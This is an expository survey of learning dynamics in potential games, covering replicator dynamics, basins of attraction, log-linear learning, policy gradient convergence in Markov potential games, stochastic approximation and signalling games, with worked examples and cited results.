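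Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked on all graphs would yield fast methods for a large class of problems that most complexity theorists consider intractable. A learning rule that was easy to compute and quickly reached the global maximum in every common-payoff game would be such a method. This argument applies to reaching the exact maximum. A smaller clique can have nearly the same average payoff, for example 0.9 for five vertices compared with about 0.92 for six.

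Researchers in computer vision have nevertheless used the discrete replicator rule to search for large cliques, as Chatterjee and Chakrabartty note. Avrachenkov and Borkar simulated a version with small random shocks on a random graph of 100 vertices, where each pair of vertices was joined with probability 1/4. The population usually concentrated on cliques of three or four vertices, rarely on five, and never on six or seven.

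Avrachenkov and Borkar infer from a formula for very large graphs that the largest clique had six or seven vertices. This is doubtful for a graph of 100 vertices, where the expected number of cliques is only about 1.1 for size six and about 0.004 for size seven. The graph may have had no clique larger than five. Still, the population spent most of its time on cliques smaller than the ones it occasionally found. When Avrachenkov and Borkar added a clique of ten vertices to the same graph, most runs found it.

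### Where paths end

When a game has several equilibria, the starting state determines which one learning reaches. Panageas and Piliouras prove that under the replicator dynamics, almost all starting states lead to stable equilibria in congestion games with linear delays and in network coordination games. Near an unstable equilibrium, small deviations grow in at least one direction. The states from which play stays nearby forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the state space, so they have zero volume. Any path that converges to the equilibrium eventually enters this surface. Tracing the dynamics backwards preserves zero volume, so the set of starting states for these paths also has zero volume. Some games have a continuum of unstable equilibria, which the proof covers with countably many neighbourhoods.

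The equilibria that remain are all weakly stable, a property that Robert Kleinberg, Piliouras and Éva Tardos defined in 2009. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one randomising player switches to playing one of their strategies for certain, every other randomising player remains indifferent among the strategies they use. The mixed equilibrium of the A/B game is not weakly stable, because a player whose partner certainly plays A strictly prefers A.

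Panageas and Piliouras also calculate exact basins of attraction, using the Stag Hunt as their example. Two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets 4 and the other gets 0. Subtracting 4 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts stag doesn't change either hunter's incentives. The payoffs become 1 each if both hunt stag, 2 each if both hunt hare and 0 each if they choose differently, which is the A/B game with hare as strategy A.

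Under the replicator dynamics, the two players' probabilities of A change at the rates

ẋ = x(1 − x)(3y − 1), ẏ = y(1 − y)(3x − 1).

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the ratio of x(1 − x)² to y(1 − y)² stays constant along every path. At the mixed equilibrium, the ratio is 1. The paths that converge to it therefore satisfy

x(1 − x)² = y(1 − y)²,

and those with x ≠ y form the boundary between the two basins. If one player starts with a probability of 0.1, for instance, the other must start above about 0.65 for both to end up at A.

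The basin of the A equilibrium covers (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.7364, of all starting pairs, and the basin of the B equilibrium covers the remaining 0.2636. In a large population the split is 2/3 to 1/3. Game theorists call the equilibrium with the larger basin in such a game risk-dominant, because its strategy is the best reply to an opponent who chooses each strategy with equal probability. Hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. It has the higher potential but a payoff of 2 instead of 5, so almost three quarters of starts lead to the global maximizer of the potential, which is the worse outcome for the players.

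### The average price of anarchy

When players maximize payoffs, the price of anarchy is usually defined as the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras define an average version, which instead divides by the average total payoff that learning reaches from random starting states. This average weights each equilibrium by the volume of its basin of attraction.

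In the two-player A/B game, the players' average payoff in the limit is 0.7364 × 2 + 0.2636 × 1 = 1.7364, so the average price of anarchy is 2/1.7364, or about 1.15. Panageas and Piliouras replace the payoff of 2 with any number w of at least 1. The price of anarchy is then at least w, because both players choosing B is an equilibrium with payoff 1, and so it is unbounded as w grows. But the average price of anarchy is at most (w² + w)/(w² + 1), which never exceeds 1.21. For w = 100 it is at most 1.01, because the basin of the B equilibrium shrinks as w grows.

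In another game, N players choose among N identical machines, and the cost is the highest load on any machine. The ordinary price of anarchy grows with N because, in one equilibrium, every player chooses a machine uniformly at random and some may choose the same one. But that equilibrium is unstable, and the average price of anarchy is 1.

The average depends on the distribution of starting states. Panageas and Piliouras choose a uniform distribution to represent ignorance of the players' initial habits, but if most people already play B, the relevant average payoff in the A/B game is closer to 1.

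Piliouras and colleagues also object that any such ratio depends on an arbitrary zero point for payoffs. Subtracting 1.7 from every payoff in the A/B game leaves all paths unchanged but raises the average price of anarchy from 1.15 to 0.3/0.0364, or about 8. They conclude that even the average price of anarchy is unbounded in congestion games once costs can be shifted.

### Inefficient equilibria that repel learners

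Piliouras and colleagues also examine the equilibria used to show that the price of anarchy in congestion games with linear delays can be as high as 5/2. In one of the standard examples, three players share six resources, g₁, g₂, g₃, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the cost of a resource equals its number of users. Player 1 uses either g₁ and h₁, or g₂, h₂ and h₃, and the other two players have the same options with the numbers rotated. If all players take their two-resource option, each has a cost of 2. If all take their three-resource option, each has a cost of 5, and this second outcome is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone still has a cost of 5.

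The tie makes the example extreme, but it also makes the equilibrium unstable. If another player might take the two-resource option, taking it is strictly better. The bad equilibrium and the states that one player's switch can reach from it tie for the lowest potential of any state. Learners who start with any positive probability on the efficient option leave the bad equilibrium. In another standard example, with four players, the bad equilibrium is a saddle point between the best equilibrium and two states of minimum potential.

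These results concern the examples that attain the worst-case bound and do not imply that learners escape inefficient equilibria in general. In the A/B game, both players choosing B is a strict equilibrium that attracts about a quarter of all starting points. Piliouras and colleagues argue that if small changes in costs made the bad equilibria in their examples strict, their basins of attraction would be negligibly small.

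### Log-linear learning

Random mistakes can move play out of a poor equilibrium. In log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, one randomly chosen player revises their strategy each round, choosing strategy a with probability proportional to exp(βuᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)), where β > 0 measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. This is the logit rule with β = 1/η, but here finitely many players hold pure strategies, and the state moves at random.

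In a potential game, the long-run share of time spent in an outcome s is proportional to exp(βP(s)). If outcomes s and s′ differ only in player i's strategy, the probability of moving from s to s′ is proportional to exp(βuᵢ(s′)), and the probability of moving back is proportional to exp(βuᵢ(s)), with the same constant. Because uᵢ(s′) − uᵢ(s) = P(s′) − P(s), the two flows are equal when the outcomes have weights exp(βP(s)) and exp(βP(s′)). All such flows balance, so these weights do not change over time. Physicists call this process Glauber dynamics, as *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) points out, and 1/β corresponds to temperature.

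In the two-player A/B game with β = 5, the weights are e¹⁰ for both playing A, e⁵ for both playing B, and 1 for each mismatch. The players therefore spend about 99.3 percent of the time at the best outcome, wherever they start, and this share approaches 100 percent as β grows. However, the rule selects the outcome that maximizes the potential, which may not maximize the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the same calculation shows both players hunting hare 99.3 percent of the time.

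Reaching the global maximum can take many rounds when β is large. Suppose both players start at B. To leave, the player whose turn it is must choose A while the other plays B, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^β). About half of these attempts fail because the same player moves next and returns to B. The expected number of rounds until both play A is close to 2e^β + 3.

| β | Share of time with both at A | Share of time with both at B | Expected rounds from B to A |
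|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 18 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 44,000 |

*Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) proves the general form of this trade-off for two-player coordination games with two strategies. The mixing time is the number of rounds until the distribution of play is close to its long-run form, regardless of where play starts. It grows in proportion to e^(δβ), where δ is the smallest difference in potential between two outcomes that are one switch apart. In the A/B game δ is 1, as in the table. For all potential games, *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) shows that mixing is fast when β is small. Players then choose almost at random, and the best outcome gets little extra weight.

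The wait also grows with the number of players. In a large population that plays the A/B game with β = 5 and starts on B, the deterministic logit dynamics settle with 0.7 percent of players on A and stay there. A finite population eventually leaves, but only after a chance run of mistakes raises the share on A to about 27 percent. The fall in the entropy-corrected potential between these two shares implies that the wait grows like e^(0.227N) for N players, a factor of about 7 billion for 100 players.

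The result also depends on players revising one at a time. Consider the two drivers who want to avoid each other, each with a delay of 1/2 when alone on a road and 1 when sharing it. Under log-linear learning with β = 10, they share a road only 0.7 percent of the time. If both revise in every round, each responds to the other's previous position. In the long run their positions are then independent and evenly distributed, so they share a road half the time, whatever the value of β.

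*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) gives the first bound on the waiting time for all potential games. With N players and A strategies each, log-linear learning brings the expected potential within ε of its maximum after a number of rounds of order

N²A⁵ (Aᴺ/ε)^(1/ε)

at most, up to logarithmic factors. For 10 players with 5 strategies each and ε = 0.1, the last factor is about 10⁸⁰. This is an upper bound, and many games need far less time.

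Log-linear learning is unlikely to reach the global maximum quickly in every potential game. Let each vertex of a graph be a player who chooses to be in or out of a set, and let the potential be the number of players in the set, minus 2 for every pair of them without an edge. The highest potential is the size of the largest clique. With β large enough, log-linear learning eventually spends most of its time at a largest clique. If it always reached one in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of vertices, NP-hard problems would have fast randomised algorithms.

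## Markov potential games: learning when actions change the situation

In the games so far, payoffs depend only on the players' current actions. In many problems, actions also determine the situation the players face next. For example, a driver's turn at one junction limits the roads available at the next. Some of these games still have a potential, and learning can still raise it, but having a potential in each separate situation does not guarantee one for the whole game.

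### One function for everyone's long-run value

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games, also called stochastic games, in 1953. In each round, the players observe a shared state and choose actions. The state and everyone's actions determine the players' rewards and the probability of each possible next state. A policy πᵢ gives player i's action probabilities in every state. The value Vᵢ(π) is player i's expected total reward when the players use the policies π = (π₁, …, π_N), with a reward t rounds ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every round gives a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

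Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ of all policies such that

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every player, every pair of policies and every starting state. The condition concerns changes of a whole policy, not of a single action. As in one-shot games, each player's value is then Φ plus a term that the player cannot influence, and at least one Nash equilibrium consists of policies that never randomise.

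### A potential in every state is not enough

Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two players and two states. In state 0, player 1 receives 2 per round and player 2 receives nothing. In state 1, the rewards are reversed. Each player picks 0 or 1 in each round. The picks don't affect the current reward, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game, but the state changes whenever the picks differ.

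Suppose that γ = 1/2, play starts in state 0, and both players always pick 0 in state 1, so that play stays there once it arrives. Only the picks in state 0 matter:

| Picks in state 0 | Player 1's value | Player 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 0 |
| Different | 2 | 2 |

Player 2 gains 2 by changing when the picks are the same, and player 1 gains 2 by changing when they differ. Four such changes lead back to the start, as in matching pennies, so no potential exists.

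A Markov game can also have a potential when one of its states does not. In another of their examples, the players first play a game like matching pennies, which has no potential. In the next round, each receives the other's first-round payoff, multiplied by 1/γ to cancel the discounting. Both players therefore collect the same total, so the whole game has a potential.

If the players' actions do not affect the transitions, a potential in every state is enough to make the whole game a Markov potential game. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers another case, in which each player has their own state, such as a position on a map, that only their own actions affect. It states that the game is then a Markov potential game if each round has a potential that covers changes in a player's own state as well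 as their action, even when policies may depend on everyone's states. But the claim requires each player's policy to depend only on their own state.

To see why, suppose that driver 1 goes north or south, while driver 2 chooses between a fast road and a slow one that lowers driver 2's payoff by 1. The drivers never share a road. At first, driver 1 is in the north and driver 2 always takes the fast road. Driver 2 then switches to taking the slow road whenever driver 1 is in the north, and loses 1. Driver 1 moves south. Driver 2 switches back, which changes no payoffs while driver 1 is in the south, and driver 1 returns north. The payoff changes from driver 1's two moves cancel, so the four changes in the moving driver's payoff add up to −1. If the game had a potential, they would add up to 0, because both drivers are back at their original policies.

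The objection does not affect Jordan and Kamgarpour's learning result, because their players observe only signals about their own states. It does affect the routing games in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021), where policies may depend on every driver's position. Fox and colleagues call these Markov potential games, but in general they have no exact potential.

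### Common rewards

If all N players receive the same reward in every state, they all have the same value V, which is a potential. The aggregate payoff is then N times the potential, so the two rise together. In other Markov potential games, the aggregate payoff is NΦ plus one term per player that the player's own policy does not affect, and it can fall while Φ rises.

For example, suppose two robots work at a poor site and can move their equipment to a rich one only by pushing together. In each round, each robot either harvests or pushes. If both harvest, each receives 1. If only one pushes, neither receives anything and the equipment stays. If both push, they receive nothing in that round, but each receives 2 in every later round and has no more choices to make. Let γ = 0.9.

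If both robots always harvest, each has a value of 10. If both push, each has a value of 0.9 × 20 = 18. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, because a robot that pushes alone loses a harvest, and one that harvests while the other pushes delays the move. The aggregate payoff is 20 when both harvest and 36 when both push.

### The natural policy gradient rule

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the player's value. In the usual softmax form, player i has a parameter for each action in each state, and the action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these parameters. The ordinary gradient is small for actions the player rarely chooses and in states that rarely occur, so learning is slow in both cases. The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001, rescales the gradient to remove both effects.

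The advantage Aᵢ(s, a) is the amount by which player i's value rises if the player takes action a now, in state s, instead of following πᵢ, and then returns to πᵢ. The other players' policies stay fixed. Weighted by the current probabilities, the advantages in each state average to zero. The natural policy gradient then becomes

πᵢ′(a|s) = πᵢ(a|s) exp(h Aᵢ(s, a)) / Zᵢ(s), where h = η/(1 − γ)

and Zᵢ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exponential multiplicative weights in every state, with advantages as payoffs. Each player needs only their own advantages, which is why researchers call the method independent, although most of the theory assumes that the players know these advantages exactly.

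### Why the potential rises

By Jensen's inequality, the normalising constant is at least 1, because the advantages average to zero:

Zᵢ(s) = Σₐ πᵢ(a|s) exp(h Aᵢ(s, a)) ≥ exp(0) = 1.

Let Gᵢ(s) = Σₐ πᵢ′(a|s) Aᵢ(s, a), the average advantage of the new action probabilities. The one-player argument for the exponential rule, applied in each state, gives

Gᵢ(s) = [R(πᵢ′, πᵢ) + ln Zᵢ(s)]/h ≥ 0,

where R is the relative entropy in state s.

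The next step links these gains to the potential. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, assume that Φ is the discounted sum of a function φ of the state and the actions, with values between 0 and φmax. They show that each player's advantages equal the corresponding advantages for Φ. A result of Kakade and John Langford from 2002 then gives the exact change in the potential:

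Φ(π′) − Φ(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_Φ(s, a).

Here a is the joint action of all players, A_Φ is the advantage for the potential under the old policies, and d′(s) is the discounted share of time spent in state s under the new policies.

If only player i updates, the inner sum is Gᵢ(s). The new policy may lead play to different states, but this only changes the weights d′(s), and every term stays non-negative. The potential therefore cannot fall, however large the step.

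When all players update, the inner sum also contains joint effects. Sun and colleagues switch the players to their new policies one at a time. A player's advantages may have changed by the time their turn comes, by at most φmax/(1 − γ) times the distance between the other players' old and new action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds these distances by relative entropies, which are part of the gains Gᵢ(s). The joint effects can therefore cancel only part of the gains:

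Φ(π′) − Φ(π) ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) [1 − √N φmax η/(1 − γ)²] Σₛ d′(s) Σᵢ Gᵢ(s).

The potential cannot fall if η ≤ (1 − γ)²/(√N φmax), so the bound on the step size shrinks as players become more patient (γ closer to 1). One factor of 1 − γ comes from the update, which divides η by 1 − γ. The other arises because the actions in one round can change the potential by as much as φmax/(1 − γ) over the following rounds.

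For the two robots, φmax is 2 and the largest safe step is about 0.0035. If each robot starts by pushing with probability 1/2, the advantage of pushing is 0.96 and the advantage of harvesting is −0.96. A step of this size raises the probability of pushing to 0.517 and the common value from 14.62 to 14.81.

Earlier proofs required smaller steps. Fox and colleagues write the update with its normalising constant, but they bound the curvature of the potential instead of applying Jensen's inequality to that constant. Their bound includes the effect of changes in which states are visited, and it requires η < (1 − γ)³/(27N²A²M). Here A is the largest number of actions and M is the largest ratio between the shares of time that two joint policies spend in the same state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) allows steps up to (1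 − γ)²/(2N(φmax − φmin)), where φmin is the lowest value of φ. With 8 players, 4 actions each, γ = 0.99 and φ ranging from 0 to 1, the limits are below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for Fox and colleagues, about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for Zhang and colleagues and about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the inequality above.

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bounds the joint effects pair by pair for a related rule, which adds a multiple of the estimated action values to the probabilities and projects the result back to a valid policy. The bound on the possible loss is proportional to η²N²/(1 − γ)³. The gains shrink only in proportion to η, so the loss becomes negligible by comparison when the steps are small enough.

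### Why the limit is a Nash equilibrium and not the global maximizer

A single agent's value is not a concave function of its policy, but policy gradient methods can still find the best policy because the problem has a property called gradient dominance. A policy's value falls short of the best by at most a constant times the steepest slope available at that policy, so a policy that no small change can improve is already optimal.

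Leonardos and colleagues show that the property holds for each player separately in a Markov potential game. If the other players keep their policies, player i faces a single-agent problem, and therefore

max Φ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π) ≤ (D/(1 − γ)) · (steepest slope of Φ in player i's own policy).

The maximum is over player i's policies πᵢ*, and D is the largest ratio between how often any joint policy visits a state and how often play starts there. A joint policy where all slopes are zero is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But the left side compares π only with joint policies that change one player's policy, so the inequality does not rule out a better outcome that requires several players to change together.

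In the robots' game, if both always harvest and then each starts pushing with a small probability e, the common value changes from 10 to about

10 − 20e + 100e².

The slope is negative because each robot usually pushes alone and loses a harvest. The benefit of pushing together appears only in the squared term. A single controller could make both robots push together with probability e and harvest otherwise. The value would then be about 10 + 80e, so gradient ascent would lead to the rich site. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between central and independent control, and note that a joint policy may be far from optimal even when no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

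The starting policies therefore matter, as in the A/B game. If both robots start with the same probability of pushing, small steps lead to the rich site when this probability is above about 9.2 percent. Below that threshold, both end up always harvesting, although the potential rises in every round.

Natural policy gradient with softmax policies also has rest points that are not Nash equilibria, because it can never raise a probability of zero. Fox and colleagues show, by the same argument as for multiplicative weights, that learning does not converge to these points if every action starts with a positive probability and the rest points are isolated. Rest points are not isolated if, for example, a player has two equivalent actions, because any split of probability between them then gives a rest point.

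### Convergence rates

A game may have several equilibria with different values, so the usual measure of progress is the Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by changing policy alone. The potential gets closer to its limit in every round, but the Nash gap may not shrink every time, so the bounds apply to either the average gap over all rounds or the smallest gap so far.

In the table, c is the smallest total probability that any player gives to their currently best actions in any state, at any time during learning. The suboptimality gap δ is the smallest difference between the advantages of a player's best and second-best actions. All the bounds also depend on γ and on how unevenly play visits the states.

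| Source | Learning rule | Rounds to reach a gap of ε | Main extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Gradient steps on the probabilities | N/ε² | None |
| Fox and colleagues | Natural policy gradient | No rate, but the policies converge | Isolated rest points |
| Ding and colleagues | Steps on action values | N/ε², or N²/ε⁴ with a smaller dependence on visits | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural policy gradient | N/(cε²) | Isolated rest points |
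| Zhang and colleagues | Natural policy gradient with a penalty for small probabilities | N/ε² | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Natural policy gradient | √N/(cδε) | Isolated rest points, δ above zero in the limit |

These bounds assume exact gradients or advantages. When the players estimate gradients from samples, the bound of Leonardos and colleagues is on the order of 1/ε⁶ rounds.

The bound improves from 1/ε² to 1/ε when the rise in the potential is related to the Nash gap itself. If the best action is better than the rest by at least δ, each round of natural policy gradient raises the potential by at least a fixed multiple of the current gap. The potential has a maximum, so the sum of the gaps is bounded and their average over K rounds is at most proportional to 1/K. Zhang and colleagues relate the rise to the square of the gap, which gives a bound on the average proportional only to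 1/√K.

The better rate has two drawbacks. Sun and colleagues require δ to be positive only in the limit, but their bound then includes a finite initial period with no stated maximum length. The constant c can also be tiny, and Zhang and colleagues cite a single-agent result in which it shrinks exponentially with the number of states, even if all actions start with equal probabilities. They remove the dependence on c by adding λ times the sum of the logarithms of all action probabilities to each player's objective. This pushes the probabilities away from zero but also moves the limit slightly away from an exact equilibrium.

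The dependence on visits can include an unstated dependence on the number of states. In the work of Zhang and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, the coefficient is one divided by the smallest share of time that play spends in any state under any policy. The shares of all S states sum to one, so the smallest is at most 1/S and the coefficient is at least S.

The constants in the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues are large even when D has its lowest possible value, 1. In that case, with two players, two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a potential of at most 10, the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after more than 10 billion rounds.

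### Experiments

Fox and colleagues compared ordinary and natural policy gradient on a routing game with four drivers. The network had two intermediate layers of two junctions each, and a driver's reward was inversely proportional to the number of drivers on the same road. Over 10 runs of each method with a step size of 0.0001, ordinary policy gradient took about 2,000 iterations to converge and natural policy gradient took about 50. With five or more drivers, the ordinary method did not converge within 3,000 iterations, while the natural method converged in fewer than 100 even with eight drivers.

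The two methods use the same step size on different scales, so part of the difference may be due to tuning. The theorem of Fox and colleagues does not explain the result, because the step size is far larger than the theorem allows. The game also has no exact potential, since the drivers can react to each other's positions.

Sun and colleagues tuned the step sizes of both softmax methods on another game, in which eight agents choose among four facilities and crowding leads to a state with lower rewards. Natural policy gradient again converged fastest.

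Zhang and colleagues give an example in which natural policy gradient stalls. Two players share a reward, one with three actions and the other with two. Each starts with equal probabilities on all actions and uses a step size of 5. From about iteration 100 to 400, the gradient and c are close to zero, although a player could still gain by switching actions. Such a stall occurs when an action loses almost all its probability early and later becomes the best reply, because its probability then takes many rounds to recover. The version with the penalty, at λ = 0.003, leaves the stall sooner but keeps a small error.

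### Hidden states and environments that respond to policies

The results above assume that all players see the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour drop this assumption for players who have separate states and are linked only through their rewards. Each player sees noisy signals about their own state, so the best action may depend on everything they have observed so far. Their key assumption, filter stability, is that each new observation shrinks the difference between any two earlier beliefs about the state by at least a fixed fraction ρ. With ρ = 1/2, at most 0.1 percent of an initial difference remains after ten observations.

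Players can base their choices on their last m observations and actions. Treating each such window as a state gives an ordinary Markov game that approximately has a potential, and an equilibrium of this game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. The players learn it without communicating. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with m, but the error shrinks exponentially. The data and computation needed are quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They do not grow exponentially with the number of players, unlike in earlier methods that relied on shared information. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative navigation task, longer windows gave more accurate equilibria.

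Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studies players who see the state but learn only from the costs they incur. The bounds on the average Nash gap after T rounds include a term that does not vanish as T grows and that increases with the influence of one player's action on the next state. If players keep their policies fixed while collecting samples, the rest of the bound is of order T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If they update after every round along one continuing path, it is of order T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as many. Neither bound depends on the coefficient for uneven visits.

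In the remaining case, the policies in use change the rules of the environment, as when travellers adapt to a routing service. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) credits Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) with the first study of independent learning in Markov potential games of this kind. The goal is a stable policy, meaning one that is best in the environment it produces. For players who take gradient steps on their own policies, Mandal proves that the average gap shrinks like 1/√T, but only down to a floor proportional to how strongly the potential responds to the policies. In an ordinary potential game, Φ is a fixed function, so the total gain over all rounds is limited. Here each change of policy also changes Φ, so a gain in one round can disappear in the next.

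Mandal also proves that a weaker goal, local stability, can be reached without a potential and without limiting how the environment responds. Local stability weights the possible gain in each state by how often the current policies visit that state. If each player runs a weighted exponential rule in every state, the local gap of the resulting mixture of policies shrinks to zero like 1/√T. But a locally stable mixture can leave large gains available in states that play rarely reaches. In Mandal's example with one agent and a chain of states, the local gap is zero while the global gap stays above a fixed positive number. With two players, local and global stability can differ even if the environment does not respond to the policies.

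## Noisy payoffs and approximate potentials

Most of the bounds in the previous section assume that players know each action's exact payoff and that the game has an exact potential. But players often see only the payoff of the action they took, while others were also experimenting, and few games have an exact potential. In either case, the potential can fall from one round to the next. Random errors average out if players learn slowly enough, but a lasting mismatch between payoffs and potential does not.

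### Learning from sampled payoffs

Suppose a player draws strategy j from the probabilities x, receives a non-negative payoff u, and then makes j slightly more likely:

x′ⱼ = xⱼ + au(1 − xⱼ), and x′ₖ = xₖ − auxₖ for every other strategy k.

The player needs to know only the payoff received. Averaged over all the strategies the player might have drawn, the change in xⱼ is

a[xⱼuⱼ(1 − xⱼ) − xⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ xₖuₖ] = a xⱼ(uⱼ − ū),

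which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size a.

Suppose two players of the A/B game each play A with probability 1/2. In one round, the probability of A rises by a if both play A, falls by a/2 if both play B, and stays the same if they differ. The average change is a/8, but the standard deviation is about 0.54a, so chance outweighs learning in a single round. Over 100 rounds with a = 0.001, the average total change is about 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.005. Over 10,000 rounds with a = 0.00001, the average total change is the same, but the standard deviation is only about 0.0005.

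Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded the general theory, stochastic approximation, in 1951. Write the update as

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ[F(xₙ) + ξₙ₊₁],

where the noise ξ has mean zero given everything that has happened so far. The averaged equation is ẋ = F(x), and round n corresponds to the time a₁ + … + aₙ. The usual step sizes, such as aₙ = 1/n, have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Because the sum is infinite, learning never runs out of time. Because the sum of squares is finite, the total variance of all the noise still to come shrinks to zero.

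A Lyapunov function for the averaged equation then works for the noisy process too. Let R(x) ≥ 0 be the rate at which the potential f rises under ẋ = F(x). If f is smooth, its change in round n is aₙR(xₙ) plus a mean-zero noise term and an error of order aₙ². The sums of the noise terms and of the errors over all rounds converge. Since f has a maximum, the sum of the terms aₙR(xₙ) is also finite, and f approaches a limit. If play kept returning near a state where R is positive, every visit would add at least a fixed amount to that sum, because play needs some time to move away. So R is zero at every limit point, and if f is a strict Lyapunov function, every limit point is a rest point.

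This argument fails if the errors have a bias that fades too slowly. A general theorem of Michel Benaïm from the 1990s covers such errors if the set of values that f takes at rest points contains no interval. Between any two of these values there is then a level that f does not take at any rest point. Near that level f rises at some minimum speed, so once the errors are small enough they can no longer push f down past it. Without the condition, small errors can add up. If every state is a rest point, for example, nothing counteracts the errors, and a bias of 1/ln n with steps of 1/n can move play any distance, because the sum of 1/(n ln n) is infinite.

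The condition holds in every finite potential game under the replicator dynamics. The expected potential is a polynomial, and for each set of strategies in use, the rest points are its critical points. A polynomial takes only finitely many values at its critical points.

Noise can still lead play to rest points that the averaged equation avoids. Suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 1/2, starts with equal probabilities and uses a constant a = 0.1. Each time the player draws the worse strategy, the probability of the better one shrinks by 5 percent. The chance of drawing the worse strategy in every round is about 8 in a million, and other sequences also make the player settle on it. The player would always learn the better strategy under the replicator equation. The noise in log-linear learning, by contrast, is deliberate and never fades, so play can always leave a poor outcome.

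### A signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in 1969 to explain how a common language could arise. A sender sees which of several states of the world has occurred and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state. The signals have no meaning at the start. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018) studies players who choose each option with a probability proportional to the total reward it has earned so far.

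The process works like drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls labelled by signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls labelled by state. After a success, each player puts back the ball they drew and adds another of the same kind. The sender's count for state i and signal j always equals the receiver's, because each success adds one ball to both counts.

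Let xᵢⱼ be the share of all balls that carry the pair (i, j), let rᵢ be the total share of state i, and let cⱼ be the total share of signal j. If M states are equally likely, the next round is a success with the pair (i, j) with probability

(1/M) · (xᵢⱼ/rᵢ) · (xᵢⱼ/cⱼ) = xᵢⱼyᵢⱼ/M, where yᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ/(rᵢcⱼ).

Hu and colleagues call yᵢⱼ the efficiency of the pair and H = Σ xᵢⱼyᵢⱼ the communication potential. The chance of success in the next round is H/M. A success adds one ball to a total of T, so the step size is about 1/T, and the averaged equation is

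ẋᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − H).

This is the replicator equation with pairs as strategies and efficiencies as payoffs. The efficiencies are not the derivatives of H, however, so the variance identity for potential games does not apply directly. The derivative of H with respect to xᵢⱼ is 2yᵢⱼ minus the average efficiency of state i and minus the average efficiency of signal j. Multiplying out gives

dH/dt = Σᵢ rᵢVarᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼVarⱼ,

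where Varᵢ is the variance of efficiency among the signals used for state i, and Varⱼ is the variance among the states that use signal j. So H never falls. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here amounts to Jensen's inequality for squares, shows that H is at least 1, the value for pure guessing.

For example, suppose there are two states and two signals, with shares of 0.4 for each matching pair and 0.1 for each mismatched pair. The efficiencies are 1.6 and 0.4, and H is 1.36, so 68 percent of messages succeed. Each variance is 0.23, and H rises at a rate of 0.46.

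The random process needs its own proof because H is discontinuous wherever a signal or a state of the world has dropped out of use, so the smoothness argument fails there. Hu and colleagues instead calculate the exact expected change in H over one round and show that it is never negative. Since H is also bounded, it converges with probability one.

But H is not a strict Lyapunov function, because it can stay constant while the record of past rewards changes. Suppose signal 1 always means state 1 and signal 2 always means state 2, but 80 percent of the balls belong to the first pair. Every message succeeds, and H stays at its highest value, 2. The two pairs have efficiencies of 1.25 and 5, so the first pair's share is falling at a rate of 0.6. It falls towards one half because the two states are equally common.

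The potential alone therefore shows only that play approaches the set of states where H stops rising. This set is larger than the set of rest points and, apart from states where something has dropped out of use, corresponds to the Nash equilibria of the game. To get from this set to the rest points, Hu and colleagues track each pair separately. While a pair's efficiency is below H, its share shrinks and its efficiency grows on average, until either its share is close to zero or its efficiency has caught up with H. They conclude that the process approaches the set of rest points with probability one, though not necessarily a single point.

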